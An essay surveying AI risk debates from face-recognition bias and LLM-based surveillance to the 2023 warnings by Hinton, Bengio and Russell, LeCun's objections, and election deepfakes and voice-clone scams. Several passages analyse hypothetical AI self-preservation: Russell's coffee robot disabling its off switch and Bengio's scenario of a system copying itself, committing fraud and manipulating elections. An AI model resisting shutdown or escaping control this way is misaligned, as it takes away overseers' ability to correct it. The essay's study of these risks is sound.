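Systems misidentify some groups of people more often than others. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. They collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of the darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men.

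The pictures were easy to classify because the politicians were looking at the camera, in even light, with neutral expressions or smiles. Earlier tests had hidden the problem because they contained few darker-skinned women. These women made up only 4.4% of the people in one of the two existing collections that Buolamwini and Gebru examined. A program tested on that collection could get 34.7% of them wrong and add 1.5 percentage points to its overall error rate.

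The 34.7% is the error rate for guessing a person's sex, which is a different task from identifying them, so it does not measure how often police software matches the wrong woman. But Buolamwini and Gebru also cite earlier research in which face-recognition systems used by American police were less accurate for women, Black people and young adults, and an investigation which found that police were more likely to run face searches on African Americans. If police run more searches on a group, using software that is less accurate for that group, both factors will increase the number of false accusations against its members.

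Biased data can also keep a bias going. Bengio (2018), in *The Montréal Declaration*, used the example of police software that predicts which neighbourhoods are most at risk. Suppose two districts have the same number of drug offences, each officer records ten a month, and the force starts with six officers in the first district and four in the second. It will record 60 offences in the first and 40 in the second. Software that assigns officers in proportion to recorded offences will recommend the same split every month, and the records will seem to confirm it. If the force instead moves one officer a month to the district with more recorded offences, all ten will be there by the fifth month.

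In the Netherlands, automated risk scores contributed to a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered many of them to repay large sums. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to score benefit applications, partly based on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but the system did not show why a score was high. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

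The model was only part of the cause. The authority had begun to pursue parents before it had the model, and officials applied the law so harshly that a small mistake on a form could cost a family its whole benefit. Even with a more accurate model, people would still have faced those rules. But the scores helped determine who came under suspicion, and parents could not challenge the reason for a score because neither they nor the officials knew it.

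Bengio and other researchers had written principles against this kind of decision. Work on *The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* started in November 2017, and over 500 citizens, experts and others took part in its workshops. The declaration says people should be able to get a justification, in language they understand, for any automated decision that affects their lives. It also says that a human being should make the final decision, which should be "free and informed", and that only humans should ever decide to kill. It opposes using AI to impose a way of life through oppressive surveillance.

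The Dutch case shows why the word "informed" matters. Officials reviewed the high-risk applications, but someone who sees a high score and no reason for it can do little except trust it or assess the application from scratch. The declaration also calls for a human decision only "where time and circumstance permit", so an office with too many cases can always say it had no time. Nobody has to obey the declaration either, which Bengio recognised when he wrote that governments would have to force businesses to use techniques that reduce discrimination.

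### Language models that read the messages

By 2024 Hinton was describing surveillance as more urgent than AI's existential threat. At the Collision technology conference in Toronto on 19 June, he said that the existential threat was the one he had talked about most, "but that's not the most urgent part". Deschamps, in *Surveillance risks posed by AI among the technology's most urgent problems*, reported his view that AI would be very good at surveillance and could help authoritarian regimes stay in power, in some cases beyond the reach of even a supreme court. Hinton did not say that surveillance was the worst danger, and a problem that already exists can be more urgent than a later one that would do more harm. His claim about regimes is a political prediction, but the Chinese study gives it some support.

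Large language models extend surveillance from recognising words to sorting messages by what they mean. Intelligence agencies have long searched messages for keywords. A search for "protest" finds a commuter complaining that a protest blocked the road, but misses friends who agree to "go for a walk" outside the ministry on Sunday. An official can ask a language model, in ordinary language, to list everyone who seems to be planning a gathering or who has become angrier with the government since the spring. The model can often recognise hints and jokes in many languages.

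Suppose a country's citizens send a billion short messages a day. A person who spent five seconds on each could read 5,760 in an eight-hour shift, so the government would need about 174,000 readers. If a message averages 50 tokens (the words and fragments of words that a language model processes), a model would have to read 50 billion tokens a day. That would cost $5,000 at ten cents per million tokens, a price that some small models had reached by 2025. The instructions given to the model and the answers it writes would multiply the bill several times, but the total would still be tiny for a state.

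False matches are a problem here too, since a model that wrongly flagged 0.1% of those messages would produce a million false alarms every day. A government could have a second, better model recheck the flagged messages and send only the worst few hundred to its officers. It would first have to obtain the messages. Brundage and colleagues recommended encryption, which scrambles a message so that others cannot read it in transit, but it doesn't protect what people post in public.

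People have already tried to build such tools for public posts. In February 2025 OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users had worked on code and sales material for software to monitor Western social media for protests related to China. The users claimed that the results went to the Chinese authorities, but OpenAI could not confirm this. The case does not show how well the software worked.

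Researchers have measured little of this. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 768 studies of AI and well-being published by the end of 2024. Of those on social cohesion, a category that includes surveillance, misinformation and concentration of power, 64% were conceptual, meaning they discussed effects without gathering data on them.

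## 2023, when leading researchers changed their minds

For most of his career, Hinton did not worry about the existential threat, the danger that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently take control from it. He and Bengio thought machines more intelligent than people were decades away. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the much more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. By September, both men had joined Russell in warning the public about loss of control, and LeCun had publicly disagreed with them.

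### The public warnings

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories described an "out-of-control race" to build digital minds that nobody could understand or reliably control. They asked whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda, take over every job and perhaps replace humanity. "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders," they wrote. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would agree on safety rules, and independent auditors would check that everyone followed them. The signatories wanted governments to impose a pause if the companies did not start one soon. Other AI research and the sale of existing products could continue.

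Bengio and Russell advised the staff who drafted the letter, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), and both signed it. Other signatories included the economist Daron Acemoglu, John Hopfield and Elon Musk, who had registered his own AI company earlier that month. The institute counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May, and a later web version of *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) shows 31,810. The early counts were unreliable because the letter reached social media early and pranksters added false names. Some real signatories said they agreed with only part of the letter.

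Nobody knew exactly what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The institute suggested limiting the amount of computation in a training run, which officials could check, although better algorithms would let companies build more powerful systems within the same limit. Some people feared that other countries would catch up during a pause, and the institute replied that six months was too short for that. It admitted that six months was also too short to set up the regulators, audits and liability rules that the letter called for. No leading company paused. But the signatories' complaint about unelected leaders did not depend on the length of the pause, because the heads of a few companies were deciding how fast to develop a technology that could change everyone's life, and voters had no say.

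Hinton did not sign. On 1 May *The New York Times* reported that he had left Google. He thought scientists should make sure they could control AI before expanding it, according to DW's summary of the interview, *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that he regretted his life's work because people could misuse it, and consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it.

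Two days later Hinton spoke at a technology conference. Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton did not blame Google. He said it might be rational to stop developing AI, but nobody would because Google had to compete with Microsoft, and the United States with China. He therefore shared the fears of the letter's signatories but not their hope of a pause. He also thought that a machine that could only write could still get its readers to act for it. Someone who can manipulate people, he said, can "invade a building in Washington without ever going there yourself", apparently referring to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

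The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May, calls in a single 22-word sentence for treating AI's threat to human survival as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. This time the organisers confirmed each signature by email or in person.

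Such a wide range of people could sign the sentence because it doesn't say how AI might cause extinction, how likely that is or what anyone should do about it. Someone who put the chance at 0.1% could agree as easily as someone who put it at 50%. The company heads also signed without promising to slow down. In Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, Bengio described them as betting that they could build machines both safe and very powerful. He called this reasonable if people could solve two problems: making machines do what people want, and making everyone use the safe method even when it costs more.

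On 25 July, Russell and Bengio testified to a Senate subcommittee alongside Dario Amodei (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Russell told the senators he doubted that more data and computing power would be enough to produce AI that matched people at everything. He wrote that language models could not deliberate for long before answering, lacked a consistent picture of the world, and could not plan over long periods. The limit on deliberation lasted only about a year, since models released from late 2024 onwards write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

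Russell warned against complacency with a story from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about it in the newspaper the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good reason not to trust confident denials, but it is a single case, chosen to make that point. I. J. Good made the opposite mistake when he expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

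Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, named four conditions for a catastrophe, all of which governments could influence: who has access to powerful systems, how far the systems' goals differ from what people want, how capable the systems are, and how much they can do in the world. He asked the senators to imagine a system with superhuman programming skills, an internet connection and a bank account, and to consider whether it would be impossible for it to copy itself to other computers, earn money by fraud, hire people who did not know whom they were working for, and manipulate elections. Nobody can guarantee that it would be impossible. But Bengio assumed the superhuman skills, and being unable to rule out these outcomes does not show that they are likely.

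### What changed their minds

Bengio had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT, according to TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, but he changed his mind gradually. He writes in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he had read Russell's *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019 and understood its argument, but didn't feel it had much to do with his own work. When ChatGPT appeared, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it used language. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, although he thought its makers had probably changed little except the amount of computing, training and data.

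This mattered because he had believed that reasoning would require new ideas. If scale alone had closed part of the gap, a few new ideas might close the rest quickly, and he had been working on one such idea for over two years. He cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI from 20 to 100 years to 5 to 20 years. Hinton, who had thought it was at least 30 to 50 years away, also changed his estimate to 5 to 20.

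These ranges are judgements rather than calculations. Bengio gave his range with 95% confidence in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* in June, then gave the same range with 90% confidence in August. It runs from 2028 to 2043, so nobody can check it yet. Researchers whose last forecasts were badly wrong may not have become better at forecasting, though rapid progress since 2023 has so far supported their new estimates more than their old ones.

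Most of their colleagues did not follow them. Bengio told Obsolete that the share of machine-learning researchers paying attention to existential risk had risen from perhaps 0.1% to 5%. He thinks some researchers find it painful, as he did, to accept that their work may do great harm. He also thinks people on both sides should look for biases in their own thinking.

Bengio returned to Szilard to explain why he wanted action before there was proof. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10%. Fermi thought the conservative response was to play this down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take every precaution. Bengio concluded that scientists should not claim more than they can support, but that decision-makers should guard against dangers they cannot prove. That is sensible, but a warning about a powerful technology can also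 persuade people to build it first. Szilard's precautions included drafting the letter in which Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to take up atomic research, and that letter helped start the American bomb programme.

### How copies of a network share what they learn

Hinton also changed his mind because he compared brains with computers. According to the University of Toronto, he said that language models had advanced rapidly and that digital systems could copy themselves and share information. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (Hinton, 2023) first describes computers that, like brains, learn to exploit the quirks of their own hardware. Hinton calls their computation "mortal" because what they have learned is lost when the hardware fails. A younger machine can learn it only by imitating the older one's outputs, which is as slow as teaching a child. Digital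 computers carry out instructions exactly, so thousands of them can run the same network with the same weights. Hinton made this argument in a Cambridge lecture in May, which the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence describes in *Two Paths to Intelligence*, and Bengio took it up.

Suppose a thousand copies of a network start with identical weights and each is trained on different text. Each copy calculates how much to raise or lower every weight to predict its own text better. The copies then exchange these changes and all apply the average, a procedure Hinton jokingly calls "very democratic" in the CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. With only three copies, if a weight is 0.50 and the copies calculate changes of +0.04, −0.02 and +0.01, all three move it to 0.51. Every copy therefore benefits from text that only one of them was trained on.

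People cannot do this because no two brains have the same connections, so the connection strengths in one would be useless in another. They have to explain things to each other in words. According to notes by Stellar Moments on one of Hinton's talks, a sentence carries roughly 100 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Hinton estimates that copies with a trillion weights exchange about a trillion bits, which is ten billion times as much information as a sentence carries. Bengio gives the rate of human speech as 39 bits a second. At that rate, a person would have to talk nonstop for more than 800 years to pass on a trillion bits. A data-centre link that carries 400 billion bits a second could send them in 2.5 seconds.

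Those figures measure bits rather than useful knowledge. Most of the trillion changes are tiny, and many copies produce much the same ones. The sentence "the bridge has collapsed" contains very few bits, but it can save a driver's life because the driver already knows what bridges are. A thousand copies also don't learn a thousand times as fast as one, because beyond a certain point extra copies mostly make the average more precise.

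Hinton told the BBC, in remarks that Fortune quoted, that copies of an AI model share knowledge as if 10,000 people all knew something as soon as one of them learned it. This fairly describes how companies train a model, but the copies that talk to the public generally keep their weights fixed. For the copies in Madrid to learn a secret told to a chatbot in Toronto, the company would have to use that conversation in later training.

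The advantage is large even with these corrections. Bengio told the Senate that a person who read all day would need tens of thousands of lifetimes to read the text used to train ChatGPT. Whoever holds the finished weights can also run as many copies as their computers allow. A system can contain a great deal of knowledge without trying to take control of anything, but Hinton worried that once people let such systems choose their own subgoals, they might seek more control because it is useful for most other goals.

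### From an ordinary goal to self-preservation

Bengio made a version of this argument about the subgoal of staying switched on in his essay *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, published in the *Journal of Democracy* that September. A system that plans compares possible actions by how likely each is to achieve its goal, and the plans in which someone switches it off are usually the least likely to succeed. If someone tries to switch it off, its best plan may be to stop them.

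Russell had reduced this to a simple case in a public exchange with LeCun on Facebook in 2019. A robot scores one point for fetching coffee and nothing for anything else. There is a 5% chance that a person will switch it off on the way, but the robot can press a button that puts this person out of action. Its expected score is 0.95 if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. A robot that maximises its score therefore presses the button whenever the chance of being switched off is above zero, without needing hatred, ambition or a fear of death.

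The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on how people set up the problem. If pressing the button loses the robot 0.1 points, it does better to leave the button alone. If the robot also gets a full point when somebody switches it off, it gains nothing by resisting. Russell's remedy is to build machines uncertain about what people want, so that they treat an attempt to switch them off as evidence that they are doing something wrong. Language models also don't simply maximise a known score. Training gives them tendencies that nobody has fully mapped. Bengio's claim that self-preservation helps with almost any goal is therefore too broad for a program that answers one question and stops. It is more convincing for an agent told to run a business for a year.

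Human Progress, a website about improvements in human life, has published the objection that this fear treats AI too much like an evolved animal, and that properly designed systems have conditional goals under outside control. Bengio argues that nobody yet knows how to guarantee a proper design. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) proposed avoiding this problem by developing systems that try to understand the world without pursuing goals in it, and using them to monitor AI agents.

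He worries about goals that people give AI deliberately as well as those that arise by accident. He told Obsolete that a small minority of people want AI systems that are smarter than humans and have interests of their own. They could build in a desire to survive. He would make that a crime, like human cloning.

In the FAQ he combined the steps into a formula. Let *A* be the claim that within ten years a midsize company will be able to afford to build a superhuman AI. If *A* is true, *B* is the claim that someone will deliberately order a catastrophe, *C* that someone will make such a system autonomous and dangerously misaligned, and *D* that existing defences will protect people anyway. The risk is then roughly

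P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

If *A*, *B* and *C* are each 50% and *D* is 80%, the result is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.2, or 7.5%. If *D* is 99%, the result falls to less than 0.4%. Nobody knows these numbers, and the formula assumes that *B* and *C* are independent, so it is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for measuring the danger. For example, someone who trusts existing defences can accept everything else Bengio says and still conclude that the risk is small.

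### Why Bengio trusts democracies more, and wants several laboratories

Bengio thinks autocracies are more likely to make unsafe decisions about powerful AI. A dictator can act quickly, but without checks and balances, mistaken beliefs go uncorrected and the dictator acts on them too confidently. A dictator also tends to put staying in power ahead of the population's safety.

He compares such a ruler to a machine-learning system trained by maximum likelihood, which adopts the single explanation that best fits the data. He says democratic decision-making is more like Bayesian reasoning, which combines all the plausible explanations, weighted by their probability. Suppose tests suggest a 60% chance that a new AI is safe and a 40% chance that it is dangerous. Turning it on would bring a benefit of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 100 if it is dangerous. A ruler who considers only the more likely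 explanation expects to gain 10 and turns it on. The Bayesian calculation gives an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 100 = −34, so the AI stays off.

The example shows why it is a mistake to ignore the less likely explanation, but real democracies do not average views this way. An election gives power to one side, and a government with 51% of the vote may ignore the rest. A view's share of the vote also doesn't measure how likely it is to be right, because a majority can share the same mistake. The companies that worried the signatories of the March letter were mostly based in a democracy, where a few executives decided what to build. Autocracies can also restrict AI when it threatens them. From August 2023, China required security assessments for public chatbots that could influence public opinion, to protect both its citizens and the Communist Party's control of information.

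Bengio's case is stronger on correcting mistakes. Soviet officials knew before 1986 about the design flaw that contributed to the Chernobyl disaster, but they did not properly warn the reactor's operators. Democratic governments hide dangers too, but journalists, courts and opposition parties have a better chance of exposing them. A democracy loses much of this advantage if it develops its most powerful AI in secret.

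His plan nevertheless includes secrecy. He wants a network of laboratories in several democracies to develop safe AI that could defend people against rogue AI. The laboratories would keep many of their discoveries from the public so that criminals and rogue systems could not use them. Each laboratory would be non-profit, because investors would push it to sell products and hoard its discoveries. It would also be independent of government, because politicians might use its AI against foreign rivals or opponents at home. Governments would still provide most of the funding. An international body would coordinate the laboratories, and their rules would forbid them to seek military or economic dominance.

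He wants several laboratories so that if one country's democracy collapsed, or its laboratory lost control of a system, the others would have AI of similar strength to oppose it. Researchers who try different approaches and share the results should also make faster progress. He also worries that allowing only a few licensed laboratories to work on the most capable systems could give their directors too much power.

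More laboratories also mean more places where something can go wrong. If each had an independent 2% chance a year of losing control of a system, five would have a 9.6% chance of at least one such failure. The network is safer only if the other four can usually contain the damage. That is plausible for a computer virus, but less so for an engineered disease, because people would be infected before anyone had made a vaccine. Laboratories that share their methods may also share the same hidden flaw. And Bengio admits in the FAQ that using AI for defence probably requires safe AI, which nobody yet knows how to build.

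Keeping the laboratories independent would also be hard. Governments that pay billions for a secret defence programme will expect some influence over it. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and set up a profit-making arm four years later to raise the money it needed. Bengio's plan replaces investors with public funding, but people would have to trust an international body to supervise work they could not see.

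### LeCun's objections

LeCun argues that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. He says humans compete for status because they evolved as social animals, whereas orangutans, which are almost as clever but live mostly alone, have no wish to dominate. Even among humans, the cleverest are rarely those who most want power. He concludes that a machine would want to dominate only if somebody built that desire into it.

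This answers a claim that Russell and Bengio don't make, since the coffee robot's only goal is to deliver coffee. LeCun addressed the robot separately in the 2019 exchange, writing that it would have no reason to survive once it had delivered the coffee. He also argued that nobody sensible would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and that engineers could add new rules if it behaved badly. The machine would also be vulnerable to physical attack, he wrote, and a second machine built only to stop it would win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

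The first reply works for coffee, but people also want agents for tasks that never finish, such as running a company or defending a network. Bengio has less confidence than LeCun in designers' good sense. In the FAQ he points to the long history of people doing terrible things and to Chaos-GPT, a program someone set up as a joke to destroy humanity. New rules help only if engineers notice the bad behaviour in time, a problem Wiener raised in 1960, and the machine lets them make the change. LeCun's defensive machine is a stronger idea, and Bengio's laboratories depend on something like it. Bengio and LeCun disagree about how hard it would be to build, and LeCun assumes that the defenders would have enough computing power and warning.

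His other main objection is that current methods will not lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every cognitive task. He says language models lack an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, and the ability to reason and plan. In 2023 he supported this with a calculation. If each word a model writes has a probability *e* of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of *n* words stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, that probability is 37% for 100 words and less than 1% for 500.

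The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never correct them. But a model that checks its own work can fix its mistakes. Models that still generate text piece by piece now write long programs and mathematical proofs in which a single uncorrected error could ruin the result.

LeCun also estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, roughly 50 times as much data as the text used to train a large language model. But much of what a child sees in one second is almost identical to what the child saw the second before. Blind children take in none of this visual data and still learn to reason, and McCarthy made a similar point in his reply to Weizenbaum. LeCun's comparison supports the claim that robots need to learn from the physical world better than it supports the claim that a system without eyes cannot become dangerous.

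The four agreed on more of this than their public quarrels suggest. Bengio told the Senate that he and LeCun thought AI still lacked something in reasoning, while Hinton thought researchers probably already had the ingredients for human-level AI. According to Bengio, LeCun also expected human-level AI within a few years to a couple of decades. Bengio's case for precautions requires only that someone may soon find what language models lack.

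LeCun answered that it made no sense to write safety rules for machines nobody had designed, just as engineers could not have made jet airliners safe before the jet engine was invented. Bengio had once thought the same, but by June 2023 he was replying that AI was well past the Wright brothers' stage, since over 100 million people already used ChatGPT, and that governments take years to prepare. He added that countries already regulate dangerous germs without specifying every germ in advance. Licensing and testing of AI can start in the same way, though some rules written for a system nobody has seen will probably be useless.

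LeCun had not changed his mind by 2026. He had left Meta at the end of 2025, and his company AMI Labs was working on "world models", systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen next, including the effects of their own actions. He wants future machines to use these predictions to search for the actions that best meet an objective, within guardrails built in by engineers. If this works, he will no longer be able to object that the technology is missing. The machines will also be more like Russell's coffee robot, which searches for the best way to meet its objective, so engineers will need a guardrail that stops them from disabling their off switch.

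## 2024 to 2026: fakes and fraud tested in real elections

Within months, elections tested one of the warnings of 2023. When Hinton left Google that year, he told *The New York Times* that false photos, videos and text would flood the internet, and that the average person would "not be able to know what is true anymore". Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, also warned in the Journal of Democracy's *Will AI End Democracy?* issue (2023) that generative AI (AI that produces text, images or sound) could fill the media and even personal correspondence with falsehoods. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk in the world. Farooq and de Vreese, in *Generative AI and Disinformation in 2024 Elections*, counted almost two billion people in over 70 countries who could vote that year.

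### Cheap to make, still expensive to spread

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, had expected no such flood. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they argue that AI makes false content cheaper to produce but no cheaper to distribute. Suppose a forger pays a video editor $300 for a fake clip and spends $20,000 on ads to show it to a million people. If AI makes the clip for $1, the total cost falls from $20,300 to $20,001, a saving of 1.5%.

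A forger doesn't have to pay for advertising if people share the clip themselves, but then its success depends on whether they want to. Kapoor and Narayanan think that people mostly accept and share false stories that fit what they already believe, and that opponents reject the same stories however realistic they look. The security expert Bruce Schneier agrees, writing in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election* that people share such things as "a form of social signaling". People who share for these reasons don't need a fake to be well made, so crude tricks work too. Somebody cut the word "not" out of a speech by the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, which made him seem to predict that Narendra Modi would win, and ordinary editing software is enough to do this.

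The argument is weaker when a campaign needs many different fakes. The video editor would charge $300,000 for a thousand versions of the clip, each aimed at a different town, and the AI would cost $1,000, while the advertising would still cost $20,000. The argument also doesn't apply to fakes that don't need a large audience, such as a swindler's phone call to one pensioner or a lobbyist's email to a legislator.

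### Slovakia, New Hampshire and Romania

Two days before Slovakia's election of 30 September 2023, an audio clip spread on social media in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the vote. Both denied having the conversation, and fact-checkers found signs that the clip was a deepfake, which is realistic AI-made audio, imagery or video of something that did not happen. The timing helped the forger because Slovak law restricts campaigning and election coverage just before a vote. Šimečka's party lost to Smer, whose leader, Robert Fico, had promised to end military aid to Ukraine.

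Nobody measured how many voters changed their minds after hearing the deepfake, so its effect on the Slovak election is unknown. Some commentators concluded that it had decided the result, but Smer won by five percentage points, or nearly 150,000 votes, which is a lot for one clip to move in two days. The clip also cannot explain why the count differed from two exit polls that had put Progressive Slovakia ahead, a difference that made the party's defeat look suspicious. Exit polls record how people have just voted, so they would already have reflected any votes the clip changed.

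On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, voters received phone calls in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them to save their votes for November. PolitiFact reported that a New Orleans street magician had made the recording in 20 minutes for $1. State investigators estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 people received the call. Biden beat the runner-up by more than 50,000 votes, so the calls could not have changed the winner even if they had kept every recipient at home.

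The true effect was probably much smaller, since the trick worked only on people who believed the president was phoning to ask them not to vote. Kapoor and Narayanan add that a human impersonator could have made the same recording. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million. A jury acquitted him of the criminal charges in June 2025.

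Romania's case was far more serious, but AI fakes had little to do with it. In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put in single figures, won the first round of the presidential election with 23% of the vote. He said he had spent nothing on his campaign. Intelligence documents described coordinated TikTok accounts and undeclared payments to people who promoted him. On 6 December, two days before the second round, the Constitutional Court annulled the election. It cited undeclared funding and the opaque use of digital technologies and AI, but did not identify a deepfake that had influenced voters.

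Hidden money and paid promoters are old methods of manipulation. AI's clearest role was in TikTok's recommendation system, which determined who saw the videos. This is a problem for Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about distribution, because anyone who can manipulate such a system gets a large audience without buying ads.

Annulling the election also had drawbacks. The judges threw out more than nine million votes, largely because of intelligence reports whose sources the public could not check. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, said in January 2025 that courts should annul elections only in exceptional circumstances and should not rely on classified intelligence alone. Romania voted again in May 2025, but the authorities had barred Georgescu from standing.

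### How fakes help politicians deny the truth

Fakes can also help politicians who really did what a recording shows. Suppose 100 scandalous recordings are in circulation and 99 of them are real. A politician who calls one of them a fake is almost certainly lying. If forgers then add 98 more fakes, there are 99 real recordings and 99 false ones, and a voter who knows nothing else about them has only a 50% chance of guessing correctly whether a given one is real. The politicians in the real recordings benefit from this doubt, and the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named that benefit the "liar's dividend".

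In August 2024 Donald Trump said that Kamala Harris had used AI to invent the crowd in a photograph of her arrival at Detroit's airport. Many other pictures showed that the crowd was real. Such a claim is much harder to refute when there is only one recording and no other witness.

Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the liar's dividend in survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a politician's scandal, and some then saw the politician dismiss the story as misinformation. The denial won back some support among people who had read about the scandal, but did little among those who had watched a video of it. The experiments took place between 2020 and 2022, when convincing fake videos were still rare, so denials may work better against video today.

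Ordinary users can also spread unfounded doubt. During Britain's 2024 general election, people claimed a candidate did not exist because his profile picture seemed to have been altered with AI software. He was real, and he received online abuse over the rumour, according to Stockwell's *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*. That spring, a video of the Labour MP Rachael Maskell looked fake because her words did not seem to match her mouth. Verdict reported that it was a genuine recording from 2015 that people were sharing as if it were new.

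### What researchers counted in 2024

Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 cases in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in elections worldwide in 2024. In 39 of them, they found no intent to deceive. A candidate in California who had lost his voice to laryngitis, for example, typed messages and had an AI copy of his voice read them to voters. In Venezuela, journalists used AI-generated presenters to report news critical of the government without exposing themselves to retaliation. The other 39 cases were deceptive, but four of those were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 cases of political deception in the database.

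The two researchers estimated what it would have cost to make a fake similar to each deceptive one without AI, for example by hiring an actor or a photo editor. The estimates never exceeded a few hundred dollars. They also cite the News Literacy Project, an American educational group, whose collection of misinformation about the US election had about seven times as many fakes made without AI as AI-generated ones. Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) later studied a database of political deepfakes and also found that only a fraction were deceptive.

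By May 2024, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, had found AI interference in 19 of the 112 national elections held since January 2023, TechInformed reported. It then counted 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election and 11 in the French and European elections combined, according to Europarabct. The American presidential campaign had far more such cases, though the institute still considered the volume moderate, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

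Stockwell, who led this work, told a parliamentary committee in January 2025 that the institute had found no conclusive evidence that AI-generated falsehoods had meaningfully affected any result in 2024. He said this was because misleading AI content was rare compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and because the people who saw it often already agreed with it. The second reason supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that false stories mainly reach people who want them.

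All these counts leave out fakes that nobody recognised, so the best forgeries are the least likely to appear in a database. Researchers also cannot see what people send each other in private. The Brennan Center, an American institute that studies democracy, points out that encrypted apps such as WhatsApp limit oversight, and that the extent of foreign interference in the 2016 US election became apparent only years later. Counts can also include videos that are not deepfakes. Kapoor and Narayanan found that one of *WIRED*'s supposed deepfakes was a video with a hired actor.

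A complete list of fakes would not show how many votes they changed. Suppose a fake lowers a candidate's support from 50% to 49.5%, enough to lose a close race. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual standard of significance, researchers would need to survey about 157,000 people before the fake and another 157,000 after it. An ordinary poll has about 1,000 respondents. If the researchers did find a drop, they would still have to show that the fake caused it. The 2024 studies are good evidence against a large, general effect, but they cannot exclude a small one in a close race. Stockwell thinks local contests are more vulnerable because voters may be more open-minded about the candidates and fewer fact-checkers are watching.

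### Cloned voices and sexual deepfakes

A swindler needs to deceive only one person at a time. Voice-cloning software uses a neural network trained on recordings of many speakers. Given a short sample of a new voice, the network computes a list of numbers that describes how the person sounds, then turns any typed text into speech that fits those numbers. By 2023 some systems needed only a few seconds of sound, which a swindler can take from a video on social media.

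In early 2025 scammers imitated the voice of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, in calls to wealthy businesspeople. They persuaded Massimo Moratti, former owner of Inter Milan football club, to transfer almost a million euros, supposedly to free kidnapped journalists. A few months later someone used AI to impersonate the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. If officials can no longer trust a colleague's voice, they have to confirm every urgent request another way.

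Scammers also exploit elections. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) lists financial scams among the main misuses of AI in that year's elections, along with attempts to keep people from voting. Nobody has a reliable figure for the total losses from voice-cloning fraud, because victims often cannot tell whether a person or a program was speaking, and official statistics usually classify a fraud by its story, such as a relative in trouble, rather than by the tool used.

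A woman whose face appears in a pornographic deepfake may suffer humiliation and threats even if every viewer knows it is fake. The Munich Security Conference cites an estimate that about 90% of all deepfakes are sexual images and videos of women made without their consent. During Britain's 2024 election, people circulated such material about several women in politics. Many of them said it had distressed them, and Stockwell warned that further cases could make women less willing to stand for office.

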